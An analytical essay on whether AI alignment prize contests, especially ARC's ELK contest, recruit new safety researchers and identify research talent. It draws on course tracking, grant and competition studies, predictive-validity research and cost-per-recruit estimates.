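Many winners of alignment prizes now work in AI safety, but this would probably be true even if the prizes had changed nobody's plans. People who can win such a contest are good at thinking about alignment and willing to do it unpaid, and they often end up in the field. To know what a contest achieved, we would have to compare the winners' careers with the ones they would have had without it, which nobody can observe.

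### A formula for additional recruits

A simple formula separates what we can see from what we can't:

additional recruits = newcomers × (chance of joining with the contest − chance of joining without it)

The number of additional recruits a contest produces is the number of newcomers who enter, multiplied by the difference between their average chance of taking a safety position within some fixed period and what that average would have been without the contest. Suppose 20 newcomers enter and 12 of them take safety positions within three years. The organiser can list 12 successful entrants, however many of them would have taken such positions anyway. If half of the 20 would have done so without the contest, it produced 20 × (60% − 50%) = 2 additional recruits. If only a tenth would have, it produced 10.

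A contest that discourages most of its losers might also leave fewer people in the field than there would have been without it.

The length of the follow-up period also matters, because accelerated recruits look like additional ones if the follow-up is early enough. A follow-up after six months would count Tomasz, the invented web developer who reached his fellowship a year sooner, as an additional recruit, but after five years he would be in the field with or without the contest.

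The formula also leaves out people like Inês, who never submit an entry. If a contest recruits mainly by attracting people to the field, they could outnumber the recruits the formula includes.

### Other reasons the winners might have joined

Four of the traced ELK winners may have been newcomers, and all four later took safety positions. The simplest explanation is that they were already interested in AI safety, since few people would otherwise spend 20 hours or more on a contest entry.

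One participant, reviewing the ELK report on a forum some months later, recalled that ARC had released it around the time that several efforts to build a community of alignment researchers were growing. The participant had moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety shortly before entering the contest. People there discussed training strategies over lunch and dinner in January and February 2022, and there were weekend retreats about ELK. Someone who went to a retreat, met a future colleague and took a safety job that summer might credit the contest, the retreat or the colleague.

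Some of that activity, such as ELK retreats, was a result of the contest. Without ELK, the organisers might have found another problem to discuss. But the participant thought there were few concrete research problems for newcomers at the time, which suggests that a replacement would not have been easy to find.

The same review contains one of the most specific accounts of ELK changing someone's career. In January 2022 the participant asked a friend from university to come to Berkeley to work on ELK together. She came, got to know other people in the field, moved there to build her technical skills and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The participant's best guess was that ELK had sped her up a lot. That would make her an accelerated recruit, though the account is second-hand and a friend's invitation was part of the cause. She is not among the named winners. The participant guessed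 that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with ELK in some way.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after the contest closed, and many people began thinking about AI for the first time. A winner who changed careers in 2023 may have been responding to that rather than to the contest.

Fellowships face the same difficulty. *Where do AI safety fellows go* analysed more than 600 people who had completed fellowships in the field, and its preliminary estimate is that around 80% still work in AI safety. It also found that about a fifth had done more than one fellowship. If each programme counts everyone who passed through it, their combined total will exceed the actual number of recruits. The analyst was looking for collaborators to work out how many would have entered the field anyway.

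### BlueDot's estimate for a course

The best available attempt at that calculation comes from BlueDot, a non-profit that teaches people about AI safety, which traced the careers of everyone it had accepted onto its 2022 alignment course. It had received 450 applications and offered 342 places. BlueDot used the CVs, AI safety experience and career plans in the applications to estimate that 18 of the 342 were already working on safety. It later searched for each person online and, in January 2024, surveyed the alumni. It concluded that 123 of the 342 now worked on safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

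BlueDot credited the course with recruiting 20 of the 105, or about 19%. On their application forms, these 20 had expressed no interest in a safety career, either because they intended to do something else or because they had not planned a career at all. BlueDot then compared their plans with what they went on to do and read their survey answers. The other 85 had said on their forms that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. BlueDot believes the course accelerated their careers by helping them find good positions sooner and do better work in them.

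The course had 324 newcomers, of whom 105 (32%) joined the field. BlueDot's estimate implies that 85 of the 324 (26%) would have joined anyway. By the formula, the course raised the average newcomer's chance of joining by about six percentage points.

A major strength of this method is that BlueDot recorded people's plans on their application forms before the course began, so hindsight could not affect the record. People asked two years later why they changed careers may remember their reasons as clearer than they were, and may give too much credit to an organisation that helped them.

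People who want a place on a course about alignment have a reason to say they hope to work on it, so some of the 85 may have been less committed than they sounded. BlueDot's method also assumes that everyone who had planned to enter the field would have done so without the course, but many people with tentative plans never carry them out. If a quarter of the 85 would have given up without it, the course produced about 41 additional recruits, twice BlueDot's figure.

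The 20 could also be too high. These people were already curious enough about alignment to apply, and some might have moved into safety without the course after ChatGPT appeared. BlueDot first writes that "most of the 20" would not be working in safety without the course, but then counts all 20 in its conclusion. If "most" means 15, the share falls to 14%. In 2022 BlueDot also did not know who was doing the reading and only sometimes heard who had attended, so a few of its successes may hardly have taken the course.

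BlueDot does not report what became of the 108 applicants to whom it did not offer a place, who could have served as a comparison group. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have made the course look more effective than it was. With 324 people in one group and 108 in the other, a study could also have reliably detected only a gap of roughly 15 percentage points or more, which is more than twice the effect BlueDot estimated.

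Even so, BlueDot's study is more careful than most. An evaluator who recently audited 17 talent programmes in AI safety found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. The programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had only asked their participants.

We can't apply the 19% directly to prizes. BlueDot's participants had discussion groups with a facilitator, and the course was meant to motivate them to work in the field and help them find openings. Most contest entrants get only a problem, a deadline and an email with the result, so a contest should be less likely to change their plans. But everyone on the course had already decided to study alignment, whereas a puzzle with a large prize might reach a mathematician who would never sign up for a course on it. If contests do reach such people, more of those who join the field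 will be people who would not have joined otherwise.

The percentage still gives a sense of scale. If it held for ELK, fewer than one of the four traced newcomers would be an additional recruit. Even if all 23 winners who could have been newcomers had joined the field, only about four would be additional recruits. Some of these people may also be in BlueDot's count, since the plans it examined date from January 2022, when ARC's contest was open.

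### What winning does in other fields

Researchers who study grants and business competitions use a better method, called regression discontinuity, to estimate how winning affects a career. They compare people who barely won with people who barely lost. Judges' scores are imprecise, so candidates just above the cutoff are on average no better than those just below it, and winning probably explains any difference in what they do next.

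In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared narrow winners and narrow losers of Dutch grants of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder ranks the applicants and pays everyone above a strict cut-off. Of the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the two highest-ranked losers. Over eight years, the narrow winners collected about €180,000 more on average, not counting the first grant. By 2018, 28% of them were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

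The early grant did not lead to more publications or citations. Narrow winners were still more likely to win a mid-career grant, partly because 59% of them applied for one and only 40% of the narrow losers did. Bol and colleagues found that leaving academia or moving abroad did not explain why the losers applied less often. About one in four of the narrow losers who applied won, so if they had applied as often as the winners, roughly 15% would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. On that rough calculation, their lower application rate accounts for about a third of the gap. The rest might come from reviewers who were impressed by the earlier grant, or from the time the grant gave winners to write a better proposal.

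The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Other researchers later repeated the comparison for 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, and found that 20% of narrow winners won later funding, compared with 18% of narrow losers. In their wider analysis, they also found signs that losers applied less often, but little sign that reviewers marked them down.

Losing can also seem to improve people's work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed it. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who remained were among the most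 cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

One possible reason is that the losers who stayed were the better ones. For example, there might be ten narrow winners and ten narrow losers, with five future stars in each group. If all the winners carry on but only the stars among the losers do, the remaining losers will look much better than the remaining winners, although losing has improved nobody. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing weak performers from the winners until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion, and the losers still did better. That test can fail if many people leave both groups, because the remaining winners may be a fairly ordinary sample of their group while the remaining losers are the best of theirs. The researchers who repeated the Dutch comparison also checked whether the remaining losers did better. They found this with some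 funders but not others, and suspected that selection explained it.

The same caution applies to Jan Betley, who won only an honourable mention in the AI Alignment Awards and later helped to lead a well-known study. His success doesn't show that missing a bigger prize helped him, or even that it didn't hurt him. People who gave up after the contest are much harder to find.

Start-up competitions resemble alignment contests more closely than research grants do. The judges are volunteers, the prizes are fairly modest and winners usually have to find funding elsewhere. Howell (2017), in *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital*, studied 87 of these competitions in the United States, with 4,328 young companies. On average, 24% of the companies later raised money from investors. By Howell's most cautious estimate, winning a round increased a company's chance of raising money by 8.5 percentage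 points, or about 35% of the average.

The cash accounted for little of the benefit of winning. Winning a cash prize, which averaged $73,000, had a smaller effect than getting through a preliminary round, and the judges almost never invested in the companies they had judged. Howell concluded that a win helps mainly by certifying a company's quality to investors who are unsure about it.

This gives some support to the idea that an alignment prize can serve as a credential, particularly for outsiders whose CVs give employers little information. However, the fund manager who recommended Alex Turner's grant did not mention his prize. The grant studies' findings on the effects of money are harder to apply to alignment prizes, because ARC paid at most $20,000 for a prize, while the NIH paid more than $1 million for a grant.

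### Why the method works badly for alignment prizes

All these studies estimate the effect of winning, which is different from the effect of holding the contest. Suppose ARC's contest taught every entrant so much that winners and losers joined the field at the same increased rate. Comparing the two groups would show no effect, even though the contest had recruited many people. Now suppose that 30% of newcomers would have joined without any contest, and that with it 30% of the winners join but only 10% of the losers, because losing discourages some of them. Winners are then 20 percentage points more likely to join than losers, but the contest has reduced the number of people joining the field.

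The effect of winning would still be worth knowing, and at first sight the ELK contest suits the method. ARC gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and an honourable mention is a kind of near miss. The trouble is the numbers. If we treat each award as going to a different person, the smallest gap that a comparison could reliably detect is about

2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/32 + 1/24) )

where p is the share of people in both groups together who later take safety positions. The 2.8 comes from two conventional standards. A study should find a real gap of this size four times out of five (80% power), and should report a gap where none exists only one time in 20 (5% significance). If half of all these people joined the field, the answer is 38 percentage points. If only 20% of those with honourable mentions joined, it would still take a rate of about 56% among the prizewinners to meet the same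 standard.

An effect that large is unlikely. If 60% of the winners and 30% of the honourable mentions had joined, most people would call the prize a great success, but a study of this size would miss the difference about 40% of the time. Detecting a difference like the one in the Dutch grants, 26% versus 10%, would take around 90 people in each group.

Restricting the comparison to newcomers makes it even weaker. At most 23 of ARC's named winners were newcomers. If the proportion was similar among the honourable mentions, about 17 of them were newcomers, and the smallest detectable gap rises to 45 points.

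The groups also overlap, which the totals don't show. ARC gave awards to proposals, and one person could submit several. In the comments under the results, one entrant disputed the counterexample ARC had used against their proposal, which had received an honourable mention. ARC conceded that it might have misunderstood the proposal, and mentioned in its reply that the entrant had won a prize for another one, so this person belongs to both groups.

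Mistakes of that kind can help a near-miss study in one way, because the more arbitrary the line between a prize and an honourable mention, the more alike the people on either side of it. But ARC published no scores, so nobody can tell which entries were close to the line. People who got an honourable mention also learned that ARC liked their ideas, which may have encouraged them nearly as much as a prize would have. Comparing the winners with entrants who got nothing would reduce this problem, but those entrants probably differed more from the winners to begin with.

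### Entrants who did not win

In the discussion after the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, one commenter suggested why entries had fallen. The commenter thought that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered at the start, then lost heart because the winning entries looked more polished and productive than anything they could realistically hope to write. The commenter had felt this way in the second round, in 2018, and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only reason to continue. Another reader wondered whether having to compete with professional researchers who already had funding had put people off.

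If the first commenter was right, the prize attracted the sort of people a recruiting contest needs and then drove many of them away. Nobody knows whether they gave up on alignment or only on the prize. Some may have correctly decided that the work didn't suit them.

Entrants to the later contests sounded happier. The ELK entrant who had picked up some machine learning thanked ARC in a comment under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and an entrant to the AI Alignment Awards said the experience was worth it. But each was commenting on a post that congratulated the winners, where disappointed entrants have little reason to comment.

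The contests also differed in what losers could learn about their own entries. Most ELK entrants could find the flaw in their idea among the counterexamples ARC published. Losers in the AI Alignment Awards could read the judges' comments on the winning entries, which showed what the judges liked but not what was wrong with the other entries.

More feedback does not necessarily keep more people in a field. *Learning from Feedback* (Howell, 2021) studied start-up competitions, only some of which privately told founders how they had ranked. To separate the effect of feedback from that of rank, it compared the gap in abandonment rates between low-ranked and high-ranked losers across the two kinds of competition. Negative feedback increased the rate at which founders abandoned their companies by 13% on average.

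Giving up after losing could be a good result for a founder with a hopeless company or an entrant with no talent for alignment research. They may do better elsewhere, and finding out early saves them time. It is a bad result when the judges are wrong. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how near they were to the cut-off, which costs nothing and might stop good candidates who came close from concluding that they have no chance.

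Few organisations in AI safety do this. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post from 2026, compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, most of which run fellowships or courses. Many sent the same letter to everyone they turned down, and almost all advised people to apply again. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is little help to people who have already taken its courses. A few did better, such as Lateral Workshop, which told its strongest rejected applicants that they had been among the top candidates, and ML4Good, which runs introductory courses and had seven versions of its letter for different situations. The author, who has received several of these letters, warns that rejection can lead people to drop out of AI safety entirely. The Dutch results make that plausible, but nobody has tested whether better letters keep people in the field.

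### A study that could settle the question

An organiser could learn much more by asking every entrant, when they submit, what they do now, what they plan to do over the next two years, how much they already know about alignment, and which courses or fellowships they have applied for. Two years later, the organiser would ask every entrant, including the losers, what they had done, and search public records for those who didn't reply. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know who won. None of this is very difficult, since BlueDot looked up 342 people and ARC's 197 proposals came from fewer people than that.

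Such a survey would allow an estimate like BlueDot's, but the organiser would likewise have to guess whether entrants would have done what they had planned. Inviting people at random would avoid this guesswork. An organiser with a list of several thousand students of mathematics and computer science could send a personal invitation to a randomly chosen half. The two halves should otherwise be alike, so any later difference in how many work in AI safety would very likely be due to the invitations.

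In an invented example, 5% of the invited students enter the contest and none of the others do. Two years later, 2% of the invited group have safety positions, compared with 1% of the rest, so the contest raised the share by one percentage point. If it affected only those who entered, it raised their chance of joining by 1% ÷ 5% = 20 percentage points, which is the difference in the formula for additional recruits. The one-point difference also includes any students the contest drew to the subject who never submitted anything, so it is the better measure of the contest's overall effect.

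The drawback is that the organiser would need about 2,300 students in each half to detect a rise from 1% to 2% reliably. Invited students would also tell their friends, as the AI Alignment Awards asked readers to do, and the difference between the halves would shrink if many of those friends were in the other half. Inviting whole universities at random would reduce this problem but require even more students.

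Randomising feedback would be easier to arrange. The organiser could send detailed comments to half of the losing entrants and a standard letter to the rest, then see which group was more likely to enter again, apply for a fellowship or take a safety position. If each of ARC's 141 unrewarded proposals had come from a different person, each group would have had about 70 people, enough to detect a gap of around 24 percentage points. That is still a large gap, but a study of the ELK winners could detect only a larger one. Contests that used the same letters could combine their results to detect smaller gaps. The experiment would help organisers decide how to treat losing entrants, but not whether to hold a contest.

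A second follow-up after five years would help to separate people who joined the field because of the contest from those who only joined sooner because of it, since anyone who would have joined anyway should have done so by then. This follow-up could be added to a study that was already running, but entrants have to be asked about their plans at the start. If an organiser now asked the ELK entrants what they had been planning in January 2022, their answers would be influenced by what they have done since.

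## How much a contest entry shows about research ability

A contest can help an employer choose between candidates even if it changes nobody's career plans. If ARC hired a winner who would have joined the field anyway, reading 197 proposals first could still have improved its choice. The size of the improvement depends on how well the quality of a proposal predicts the quality of its author's later research.

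### Predictive validity

Psychologists who study hiring judge a selection measure by its predictive validity, the correlation between scores on the measure and later job performance. A validity of 0 means the scores predict performance no better than chance, and a validity of 1 means they predict it perfectly. A contest entry is a work sample, so the validity figures for work samples in other jobs are the natural place to start.

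For more than two decades the usual figure was 0.54, from a 1998 summary by the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that such summaries had overestimated the validity of many selection measures, typically by 0.10 to 0.20, because of a statistical correction. A firm can compare scores with performance only among the people it has hired. If it hired them for their high scores, their scores will be similar and the correlation will be weaker than among all the applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. But in about 80% of the studies, the people who took the test already had the job, and their employer had almost never used that test to hire them. Their scores varied nearly as much as applicants' scores would have, yet earlier researchers had applied the full adjustment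 to them too.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues compared the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column of the table below gives the range that should cover about four in five workplaces.

| Selection measure | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
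| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

A validity of 0.33 means that differences in work-sample scores account for about 11% of the variation in later performance (0.33 squared). Work samples are therefore modest predictors, but they are far better than years of experience, which predict almost nothing about performance. An organiser who reads proposals and ignores CVs loses little by not knowing how long each entrant has worked.

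Sackett and colleagues add that work samples generally don't suit jobs that people learn after they start. This is a problem for a contest aimed at newcomers. Someone who first reads about alignment in January may write a poor proposal in February and a good one by the summer, but the judges would see only the poor one.

The estimates are averages over many jobs, few of which are likely to resemble alignment research. A direct estimate for a prize would need every entrant's score and a later measure of their research, but ARC published no scores. About 0.3 is a reasonable guess for a contest like ELK, and 0.5 is an optimistic one.

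### Choosing the best 32 of 197

A simple rule turns validity into a prediction:

expected later performance = average score of the people chosen × validity

Suppose the judges score all 197 entries and choose the best 32, or 16%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chosen entries' average score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for all entries. This is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share chosen (0.246 ÷ 0.162).

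At a validity of 0.3, the winners' expected performance as researchers is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 standard deviations above the average entrant's, or better than that of about 67% of entrants. At a validity of 0.5, it is 0.75 standard deviations above the average, or better than that of about 77%.

Under the same assumptions, a lottery would give prizes to about three of the 20 entrants who would make the best researchers (the top tenth). Judges whose scores have a validity of 0.3 would pick about six of them, and at 0.5 they would pick about nine. Even at the optimistic figure of 0.5, more than half of the best future researchers would win no prize, so we should expect cases like Jan Betley's success after an honourable mention.

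ARC wanted one or two researchers, not 32. The highest of 197 scores would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so if ARC had hired only the top scorer, it could have expected that person to perform about 0.8 standard deviations above the average at a validity of 0.3, and nearly 1.4 at 0.5. A contest is more useful to an employer who can be this selective. But the top scorer may already have a job they like, and the employer then has to consider people who scored lower.

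Several assumptions behind these figures are doubtful, including that each person sent only one entry. ARC's first 30 proposals came from 25 people, and at that rate 197 proposals would have come from about 164. Choosing 32 people from 164 instead of 197 would lower their average score from 1.5 to 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. People who enter several times also have more chances to win, so a prize may partly reflect how much free time the winner had.

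The calculation also requires that prizes go to the highest scores, that the validity is the same for strong and weak entrants, and that both scores and research ability follow a normal distribution. The last assumption matters most because, if a few researchers produce most of the valuable work in a field, an employer cares less about the average winner than about the chance of finding one of those few, and a normal distribution may give a badly wrong estimate of that chance. Finally, the calculation describes winners only relative to the average entrant. If contest entrants are on the whole weaker than job applicants, the best of them may be no better than an ordinary applicant.

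### ARC's doubts about its own judging

ARC awarded prizes only to proposals that survived every counterexample on its list, rather than scoring entries on a scale. Many proposals with interesting ideas failed, so ARC warned against reading much into the lack of a prize. Somebody with an unusual idea and one familiar flaw could win nothing, while somebody who carefully repaired a common idea won thousands of dollars. Avoiding known flaws is part of the work at ARC, so the rule tested a relevant skill, but it gave little credit for originality.

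A yes-or-no result also loses information. If ARC had ranked everyone and the ranking had a validity of 0.33, the validity would fall to about 0.22 for an outside employer who knew only whether a candidate was among the 32 winners. This is a good reason for other employers to read the entry as well as the line on the CV.

It was also not always clear whether an entry had survived the counterexamples ARC had already published. Some entrants proposed letting the reporter choose which parts of the predictor's state to read, and penalising it for reading too many. ARC's counterexample to this had the same structure as a published one but was not technically the same, so ARC found it slightly ambiguous whether such entries deserved a prize. Most of them also contained other ingredients that needed a harder counterexample, which made the decision easier.

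Inconsistent judging lowers validity by adding noise to the scores. If perfectly consistent judges would reach a validity of 0.40, and 36% of the variation in the actual scores is error, the validity drops to 0.40 × √0.64 = 0.32. The shift in ARC's standards between the two halves of the contest is one of the easier errors to deal with, because a recruiter can avoid it by comparing people only with others from the same half. Errors about single entries are harder to deal with, because nobody knows which entries they affected and ARC did not have time to correct them.

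The similarity of the proposals also makes judges' scores a weaker guide to differences in quality. Suppose real differences in quality account for two thirds of the variation in scores, and judges' errors for the rest. If the entries were only half as spread out in quality and the errors stayed the same size, real differences would account for only one third. When sixteen people or teams submit versions of one strategy, a recruiter can still see who blocked the hidden messages, but the ranking among those who did may depend mostly on how a judge interpreted a paragraph.

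### What a proposal leaves out

Even if judges assessed a proposal perfectly, it would show only part of what a researcher does. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when trying as hard as possible, from typical performance, which is their average over a long period. In a US Army research project of the 1980s, for example, soldiers performed assigned tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer checked off each step. Most soldiers probably did their best for that short time. How well they looked after radios on an ordinary day would also depend on how much effort they usually made.

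An ELK proposal is closer to a measure of maximum performance than typical performance, because entrants had a deadline, a large prize and a single puzzle. They also worked for many hours without a supervisor or a salary, which shows more motivation than sitting a test. But a few weeks of enthusiasm is poor evidence of how someone will behave in the second year of a project that is going badly.

Entrants also didn't have to decide what to work on, which is one of the hardest decisions in research. ARC supplied the question, a definition of success and a list of ideas that had already failed. A prize for any good work on alignment, like the one Mowshowitz and Slepnev ran, shows more about how an entrant chooses a problem. But the judges have to compare a paper on learning agents with an essay on a research agenda, so their scores will be less consistent.

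Written entries show little about how well someone collaborates. An organiser can learn something about this by sending back an objection and inviting another attempt, since much of working with colleagues is dealing with their criticism. Experimental skill is harder to see in a contest about theory. For entrants like Betley and Sam Marks, who went on to experimental work, a task that involved training or testing a model would have been a closer sample of their later work.

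### Olympiads and programming contests

Researchers have followed the entrants to some older contests for decades. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants, who are still at school, attempt six problems for up to 42 points. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations.

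About 22% of the contestants earned a PhD in the subject, so an extra 11 points went with a substantial increase in that share. A rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.27 between a teenager's score and earning the PhD, close to the figure for work samples. The comparison is loose, partly because taking a PhD is a career choice as well as an achievement. The contestants had also already outperformed most of their country to reach the Olympiad, so a wider group might show a stronger correlation.

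In the same study, points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on easier ones, which is a reason for prizes to include questions that most entrants will fail. Contestants who just reached a higher medal were no more likely to take a PhD than those who just missed it. The medal itself therefore seems to have had little effect, and scores probably predict careers because they reflect contestants' ability or interest in mathematics.

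Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, compared five Olympiads by checking which medallists later won one of 126 major science prizes. About one in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won one, compared with one in 862 undergraduates from Caltech, the most successful of the ten leading universities in the study. They found one prizewinner in chemistry and none in biology. The chemists had not abandoned science, since 66% of the top 100 scorers in the 2000 chemistry Olympiad earned doctorates, about the same as in mathematics.

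Contestants from the mathematical Olympiad also won prizes in other sciences, so Agarwal and colleagues doubt that mathematics depends on talent while laboratory science depends on equipment and luck. They suggest that mathematics contests may pose better problems for identifying scientific ability, or may attract a larger pool of talented people. In either case, a contest can predict who will become a scientist without predicting who will become an outstanding one. ELK is a pencil-and-paper problem, so it is closer to the mathematical Olympiad than to the chemical one, which is mildly encouraging for employers who want theorists.

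An Olympiad score might show less about research ability than an ELK entry. Agarwal and Gaule point out that Olympiad problems have known solutions, and that contestants must find them in a few hours without books or colleagues. ELK had no known solution, and entrants had weeks to read and discuss it. But an Olympiad score might also show more, because graders can tell whether a proof is correct, so their scores contain much less error than ARC's judgements did.

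The Olympiad results also show that ability is not enough to sustain a research career. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% fewer mathematics papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why, but weaker universities and the need to earn money are likely causes. An alignment contest may identify an equally able person who then has no way to continue in research, and a single $5,000 prize will not change that. Contests also miss able people who never enter. Fewer than 10% of Olympiad contestants have been women, and Agarwal and colleagues note that some gifted people dislike competitions.

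The best-known evidence against hiring from contests comes from a talk by Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. He said the company had used machine learning to find out which features of its employees predicted good work. He was surprised to learn that winning programming contests was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job" (quoted in *Berkson's paradox*, 2015). He suggested that winners were used to producing solutions quickly and moving on, while the job rewarded people who slowed down and made sure things were right.

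This widely repeated claim has a serious flaw even if the correlation was real, because Google's data covered only people it had hired. Suppose an employer scores candidates from 0 to 100 on contests and from 0 to 100 on everything else that matters for the job, and hires anyone with a total of at least 150. A contest champion with 100 points needs only 50 on the rest, while somebody with 50 on contests needs 100. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among the candidates, their correlation among the people hired is −0.5. The champions look like bad employees only because the firm accepted them with weaker qualifications in everything else.

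Google may well have done this. In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) recalls getting an internship there after one phone interview. He had a physics degree, no experience and a good result in Code Jam, Google's own contest. Furrow, who later led the engineering for Code Jam, adds that the study gave the same label to the winner of a major tournament and someone who lost in an easy regional round. The study therefore measured participation rather than performance. He admits that his account of it rests partly on hearsay and old memories.

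Norvig has since withdrawn the finding, explaining that the correlation held in a small initial data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data. He draws the lesson that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some false correlations and can always make up a story to explain them. The story that contest winners are hasty was plausible enough that people kept repeating it for years without the evidence.

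The remaining evidence is weak in either direction. Even if winning contests did not predict performance among Google's employees, it might have done so among applicants, because those who had won little had to be good at something else to be hired. The same problem would affect a test of the ELK contest that compared the winners who now work at Anthropic with their colleagues there. All of them passed Anthropic's own selection, so finding no difference would be little evidence about whether ARC had judged the entrants well.

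### Entries that AI could have written

Judges can no longer assume that entrants wrote their own proposals, as they could in the ELK contest, which took place before ChatGPT existed. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. Such models can also write 500 words on the shutdown problem or prove a short theorem like Maximilian Snyder's. Judges can still check whether such a proof is correct, but they can no longer tell from that who thought of it.

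Forecasting contests show how quickly this can happen. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won the cup before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The best human forecasters have not fallen behind. In a separate comparison by Metaculus, a team of ten professionals finished level with a team of the ten best bots, and Wilson (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026) found that four of the professionals beat every individual bot. But an employer can no longer tell whether a good result from an unknown entrant came from a talented forecaster or a capable bot.

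AI-written entries can make a contest much less useful for selecting researchers. Suppose half the entrants in the earlier example submit proposals that a model wrote with almost no help, and these proposals score one standard deviation higher on average than the others. Those entrants would win about 27 of the 32 prizes. If they are as good at research, on average, as the rest, the winners' expected performance would fall from 0.45 standard deviations above the average to about 0.1.

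Models also make it easy to enter. In October 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap response to AI. A contest with a large prize and a short word limit is at least as exposed to a surge in submissions. If it attracts ten times as many entries, the judges will have to read each one faster, and their scores will become less consistent. A cap on entries per person is an obvious precaution.

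Organisers could require entrants to disclose how they used AI. This is easy to do and may produce useful information, but it relies on entrants being honest, and if judges mark down those who admit to using a model, people who lie gain an advantage. A ban on AI use has the same problem and is harder to justify when researchers use these tools every day.

Talking to the entrants is more reliable. The ELK game suits this well, because a judge can invent a new counterexample and ask the entrant to repair the proposal on the spot. Somebody who understands the idea will at least see where it fails. The interview should be structured, with the same kind of challenge and scoring for everyone, since Sackett and colleagues put the validity of structured interviews at 0.42 and of unstructured ones at 0.19. In 2022 an interview would have added to what a proposal showed. If interviews had a validity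 of 0.42, proposals had a validity of 0.33, and the two had a correlation of 0.3, using both would have given a validity of about 0.47. Where AI has made the proposal nearly worthless as evidence, most of the information comes from the interview, and judges mainly use the written round to choose whom to interview. Live questions also favour people who think quickly, although alignment research rarely requires an answer within the hour.

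The alternative is to let entrants use AI freely, as ARC does in its 2026 contest, and judge how well they direct it. The argument for this is that work samples, which are tests that closely resemble the job, tend to predict performance best. A large part of a researcher's job is now to instruct models well, divide a problem between them and check their output, so a contest that bans AI tests people on work they will seldom do.

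People do seem to get very different results from directing AI. Wilson reports that in the Metaculus comparison, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Some of that gap may come from luck, or from makers who could pay for a stronger model. Contest organizers would have to give everyone the same model and budget before they could credit the rest to skill.

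For alignment, the hardest part of directing a model is knowing when it is wrong. ARC can run the algorithms in its new contest and measure their accuracy, so entrants can find out whether the model has succeeded without using their own judgement. ELK proposals can't be checked this way. If someone submits a model's fluent argument without noticing the flaw, that matters to an employer, but the judges learn of it only if they find the flaw themselves. An organiser could instead give every candidate the same AI-written proposal, containing a mistake the judges already know about, and ask what is wrong with it. Candidates could use any model, as long as the judges had first checked that the models could not find the mistake unaided.

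## What a recruit costs by prize, course, fellowship and hackathon

To compare prizes with courses, fellowships and hackathons, an organiser needs to know what each additional recruit cost:

cost per additional recruit = (prize money + staff time + entrants' time, if counted) ÷ additional recruits

ARC paid $274,000 in the ELK contest. Nobody knows how many additional recruits the contest produced, so the table gives the cost per recruit if it produced one, three or five. Five is optimistic, since applying BlueDot's rate for its course to the named winners gives at most about four.

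| Additional recruits | Prize money only | Prize money and judging time | Half of the prize money credited to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $274,000 | $313,000 | $137,000 |
| 3 | $91,000 | $104,000 | $46,000 |
| 5 | $55,000 | $63,000 | $27,000 |

The judging figures are based on an assumed two hours of ARC researchers' time for each of the 197 proposals, at $100 an hour. That comes to about $39,000, or ten working weeks for one person. ARC had only two researchers, so the interruption to their own work may have mattered more than the money.

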